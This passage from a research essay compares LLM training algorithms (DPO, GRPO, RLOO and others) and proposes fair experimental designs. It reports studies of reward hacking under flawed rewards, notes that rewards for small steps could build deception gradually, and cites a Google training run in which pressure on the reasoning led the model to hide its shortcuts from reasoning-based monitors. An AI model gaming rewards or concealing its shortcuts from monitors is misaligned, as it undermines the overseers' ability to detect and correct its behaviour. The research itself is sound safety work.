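as the difference in reward between the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$, and adjusts the policy to increase it. Two of its variants appear in the table below. KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and SimPO drops the reference model and divides by length. Supervised fine-tuning means imitating worked solutions. The GRPO runs used groups of four and no KL penalty.

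All the models trained only on grade-school maths. The first three columns of scores are for models with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Method | Grade-school maths | Competition maths | General tests | Grade-school maths, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | – | 59.3% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 27.0% | 59.1% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 26.5% | 59.2% | 83.9% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 26.6% | 59.4% | 80.2% |
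| SimPO | 38.7% | 26.7% | 59.0% | 85.8% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | 26.6% | 59.5% | – |

The best and worst methods differed by 19.3 points on the training task, 0.54 on competition maths and 0.47 on general tests. SimPO was the worst method at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion.

Li also trained 20 variants of DPO with five seeds each, and none was significantly better than the original. Li ranks the influences on accuracy across all these results: model scale accounts for about 50 points, the broad type of training for about 10, training on the model's own new responses instead of a fixed set for about 9, and the loss function for about one.

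### What the ranking measures

The 50 points for scale mostly reflect a gap that existed before this training began. Before training, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 19.6% and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.8%, a difference of 56 points. Part of that may come from the prompts, which included eight worked examples before each question for the larger model and none for the smallest. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, training added between 0.6 and 10 points, so most of the gain depended on the choice of method.

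The small gaps on other tests are also weaker evidence than they look. On general tests, every trained model scored within 0.3 points of the untrained one, so the methods had little chance to differ. On competition maths, the gap of 0.54 points is no larger than the standard error of each score, which is about 0.6 points from the choice of problems alone, given 5,000 problems and scores near 27%.

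The test of DPO variants doesn't support the figure of one point for the loss function. The original DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. With that much variation and five runs each, two variants would have to differ by about six points to meet the strict significance threshold Li used to allow for 19 comparisons. The best variant scored 4.1 points above the original, which was not a significant difference. SimPO, which scored 11.5 points below it, was the only variant to differ significantly. The experiment therefore shows that no variant was much better than DPO, but it doesn't rule out differences of several points.

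Variants of GRPO differed far more in Li's own results. At 1.5 billion parameters, the standard version scored 58.0%, GSPO 39.6% and CISPO 5.2%. The GSPO score comes from a checkpoint after the first of three passes through the data, and the CISPO run was plainly broken, with clipping active on 73–85% of tokens. These scores are poor estimates of what the algorithms can do, but they show that a setting or a bug can easily have a larger effect than the supposed one-point difference.

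The reversal with scale is partly due to how answers are scored. The table uses strict scoring, which requires a particular format, while flexible scoring extracts the number from anywhere in the response. Under flexible scoring, SimPO's 7-billion-parameter model falls from 85.8% to 81.0%, behind DPO at 85.0% and KTO at 82.5%, and supervised fine-tuning rises to 80.3%. The gap between the best and worst method shrinks from 9.4 points to 4.7. So the methods changed how models present their answers as well as how often they reason correctly.

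An earlier comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also left it unclear what counts as the algorithm. It separated the algorithm from the preference data, the reward model and the training prompts. But switching from DPO to PPO also adds a reward model and replaces a fixed set of responses with new ones from the current policy. An effect of the switch could come from the new responses rather than from how PPO calculates an update.

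### Ceilings and speed

Two algorithms can look different in the middle of training and end in the same place. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated speed from final performance by fitting a curve to each run:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R(C)$ is the pass rate on held-out problems after computation $C$, $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed to reach half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The next table applies the formula to three invented recipes with $R_0 = 0.20$ and $B = 2$.

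| Recipe | Ceiling | $C_{\text{mid}}$, in GPU-hours | Pass rate after 2,000 | After 4,000 | After 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.60 | 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Slow | 0.60 | 4,000 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Slow with a high ceiling | 0.70 | 6,000 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

A researcher who stopped after 4,000 GPU-hours would rank the recipes in the wrong order.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such comparisons, mostly training an eight-billion-parameter model on maths problems. From three repeat runs, they estimated an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling. Results were similar whether they divided advantages by the spread of each group, by that of the whole batch, or not at all. The curves also barely changed when they varied the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32 while holding the total constant.

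Other choices did raise the ceiling. Computing the model's last layer in a more precise number format raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and larger batches and longer responses also raised it. A much larger mixture-of-experts model passed the smaller model's best performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. Runs with smaller batches stopped improving on outside tests while they were still improving on problems like the ones in training.

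The loss function's effect depended on the rest of the training recipe. In Khatri and colleagues' first experiments, CISPO and GSPO reached much higher performance ceilings than DAPO. They then combined the best choices into one recipe and reversed them one at a time. Returning to DAPO's loss slowed training but gave a similar ceiling. The more precise last layer, which had helped a great deal before, also made little difference to the eight-billion-parameter model in this recipe. A weaker component seems to matter less when the rest of the recipe is well built, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding that several algorithms became almost indistinguishable in FP16.

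This is strong evidence that the loss often affects speed more than final accuracy. But the experiments left out the conditions under which the mathematics predicts a different end result. GRPO's fixed point is altered only when there is a KL penalty, and the experiments used none. GRPO exaggerates slight preferences only when rewards differ slightly, and the experiments mostly scored answers as right or wrong.

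The distinction between how fast a model learns and the level it eventually reaches also applies to bad behaviour, since a hacking rate measured after a fixed number of updates doesn't show how high the rate would go with more training.

### Is GRPO special?

In Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, Lambert writes that "GRPO is not a special RL algorithm." It computes advantages in nearly the same way as RLOO and takes its clipping from PPO. He thinks decisions about batching and infrastructure often matter more than small algorithmic details.

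The history of reasoning models gives him some support. Kimi k1.5, released on the same day as DeepSeek's R1, was trained with a form of policy mirror descent, another relative of the policy gradient. The Open-Reasoner-Zero team couldn't get GRPO to work well and used PPO instead. Their 32-billion-parameter model matched one of the same size that DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning. These projects also differed in their data, so they show that several algorithms can produce a strong reasoner, but not that the algorithms are equivalent.

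Lambert puts more weight on the choice of training problems. The Kimi team removed multiple-choice and true/false questions because a model can guess the answer and earn the reward despite bad reasoning. Removing them prevents training from reinforcing this exploit, whichever algorithm is used.

He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that if a new algorithm doesn't beat the baseline by about a factor of two, the gain probably comes mostly from tuning or another confounding variable. RLOO's hacking rate in Yao and colleagues' test was about 1.3 to 1.4 times GRPO's, which would fall short of that standard. The rule is only a reason for scepticism, though, and a small difference can be real if enough repeat runs confirm it.

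### Does the ranking carry over to behaviour?

Li and Khatri and colleagues scored only correct answers, which would have missed a difference like GRPO's overconfidence in the gene experiment.

Li's core comparison also didn't include PPO or RLOO, and the one-point figure came from DPO variants, which learn from fixed pairs of responses. Most of the ways a reinforcement learning algorithm might alter behaviour can't arise in that setting. There are no groups of new responses to normalise, and the model can't discover an exploit by trying it. A small effect among DPO variants is therefore weak evidence about GRPO and RLOO.

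The best measurements of how reward and model scale affect bad behaviour come from experiments that Yao and colleagues ran separately from their comparison of algorithms. They trained models with GRPO to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. The simplest reward depended only on whether the model refused and how long its response was. On a dangerous question, a refusal earned 3 points and any other response lost 3. On a harmless question, a refusal lost 1.5 points and any other response earned 1.5. Each word subtracted 0.01 points, and a response of more than five words earned a bonus of 0.1.

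This reward has two obvious flaws. A meaningless six-word reply to a harmless question earned 1.54 points, while a careful answer of 50 words earned 1.10. The reward also favoured refusal when the model was unsure. If a question has a probability $p$ of being dangerous, refusing earns more on average when

$$3p-1.5(1-p)>-3p+1.5(1-p)$$

which is true whenever $p$ is above one third.

A better reward gave up to three extra points for using the same words as a reference answer. A third version also gave credit for mentioning objects in the image and penalised words that appeared in neither the reference nor a list of those objects. The table shows the share of responses to 320 test questions that a larger model classified as reward hacking.

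| Parameters | Refusal check only | With reference answer | With reference answer and image objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The reference answer cut hacking by 17 points in the smallest model. Scaling the model from 2 to 32 billion parameters cut hacking by 24 points under the simplest reward, but nearly all of that drop came by 8 billion. The gap between the first two rewards at 8 billion parameters is only about 15 questions and could be chance. Even in the largest model, the simplest reward did harm overall. The judge scored 54.9% of the model's responses lower than those it gave before reinforcement learning, compared with 26.4% under the better reward.

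Rewarding mentions of objects made hacking slightly more common at every size, probably because a model can name an object without using it in its reasoning. On a separate task about charts, Yao and colleagues had a large model judge whether each response actually used the image, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. A more elaborate reward helps only if the policy can't easily satisfy the new part.

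The gap of 15 to 20 points between GRPO and RLOO is about as large as these effects, but it was measured with a much harsher reward, which reinforced one stock refusal, and with different data and starting models. The algorithm's effect could disappear under a reward with no easy exploit, or grow under one with a high-scoring exploit that is hard to find. Testing this would require running both algorithms under both kinds of reward.

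Any such ranking also depends on how far researchers vary each factor. Li's largest model had 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, whereas a study that compared models of 6 and 7 billion parameters would probably conclude that scale hardly matters. Likewise, the choice of reward will seem more important if the reward is wrong on most prompts than if it is wrong on a few.

### What the data and starting model make possible

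Changes to the data can have the largest effects. In the hint experiment, changing only how often the user's hint was right took a model from ignoring wrong hints to copying almost all of them.

The starting model also limits which behaviours training can strengthen. Clay and colleagues tried to train models to produce a film quotation about life and a box of chocolates, rewarding only the exact words. Qwen2-7B, which produced it about 3.5% of the time at first, made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned to produce it reliably. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned. Models first trained to avoid the quotation also failed. A reward that gave partial credit for coming closer could teach behaviours that the starting model almost never showed.

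The same should apply to undesirable traits. If a model almost never deceives its user, a reward for successful deception may have nothing to strengthen, but a reward for small steps towards deception could build the habit gradually. Clay and colleagues deliberately left the choice of algorithm out of their study, so their results don't show how its effect compares with these influences.

### Training pressure on the reasoning

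A small training run at Google suggests that changing what the training acts on can make a model less open about its shortcuts. Google analysed the run to estimate the effect of putting direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

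During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

As a rough estimate from these figures, a monitor that relied on the model's reasoning would have reported a slight improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46.

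Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. So letting the grader see the reasoning probably caused the decline in mentions in the other run. The comparison doesn't show that it caused the hacking itself, which often becomes more common when a reward has a flaw.

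The result also complicates comparisons of algorithms. If one team's grader is shown the model's reasoning and another's isn't, their models may differ in honesty for reasons unrelated to the choice between GRPO and PPO.

### How to run a fair comparison

A fair test would use a single training program and change one component at a time, such as the source of the baseline or the division by the standard deviation. Every run would use the same starting model, prompts, grader and number format. Researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each algorithm, with the same number of trial runs, because the same settings can work well for one and badly for another. In the multiplication experiment, changing the learning rate alone greatly changed how far a shared exploit spread. The learning rate should be chosen by answer quality on held-out tasks, since choosing it by the trait being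 compared could hide a difference between the algorithms.

The same β restrains GRPO and RLOO differently, so using one value for every algorithm doesn't equalize the effect of the KL penalty. Researchers can instead save checkpoints throughout each run and compare those with the same measured divergence from the reference model. They should also report runs with no penalty, since Golechha and colleagues found signs that the penalty changes whether a model reasons openly about cheating.

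The number of repeat runs depends on how much the trait varies between seeds. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ between two algorithms, each needs roughly

$$n\approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{d^2}\approx 16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. In Zhao and colleagues' programming experiment, the hacking rate under GRPO without a penalty had a standard deviation of 7.8 points. With that much variation, five runs of each algorithm would be enough to detect a gap of 15 points, but a gap of 5 points would take about 39.

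Researchers also need to check that changing the seed changes the run. Li found that DPO had scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds because a PyTorch default kept the training data in the same order whatever the seed. After Li fixed this, the three scores were between 48.2% and 49.6%, so the original runs were identical and had scored high by chance.

Several rewards are necessary because the algorithms' predicted weaknesses differ. Each row of this table describes a reward that would test a different prediction.

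| Reward | Prediction |
|---|---|
| A coin flip | Clipping with several updates per batch strengthens existing habits, while RLOO with one update leaves them alone on average. |
| Correctness, plus a tiny bonus for flattery | With a KL penalty, GRPO flatters more than RLOO when answers are otherwise equally good. |
| Correctness, plus a large bonus for a rare exploit | RLOO learns the exploit sooner, and GRPO catches up in a longer run. |
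| Correctness alone | The algorithms differ mainly in speed, calibration and traits that accompany correct answers. |

The tests should include prompts unlike those in training. For example, a model rewarded for flattering people about their essays could be tested on medical questions, and a model trained with a faulty code checker could be tested on tasks with no checker. In some tests, the developers' instructions should conflict with what the grader rewards. A judge not used in training should score the responses.

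Such a study would be cheap with small models. Three algorithms, four rewards and ten seeds would require 120 runs. Li's GRPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters took about 2.8 GPU-hours each, so the full set would take about 340 GPU-hours and cost roughly $1,000 before tuning, at Li's estimate of $3 an hour. If each run instead took 16,000 GPU-hours, as in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the set would take 1.9 million GPU-hours, nearly five times the computation in their entire study. A practical plan would be to run the full set on a small model, then repeat the comparisons that showed the largest differences on a much bigger model with fewer seeds.
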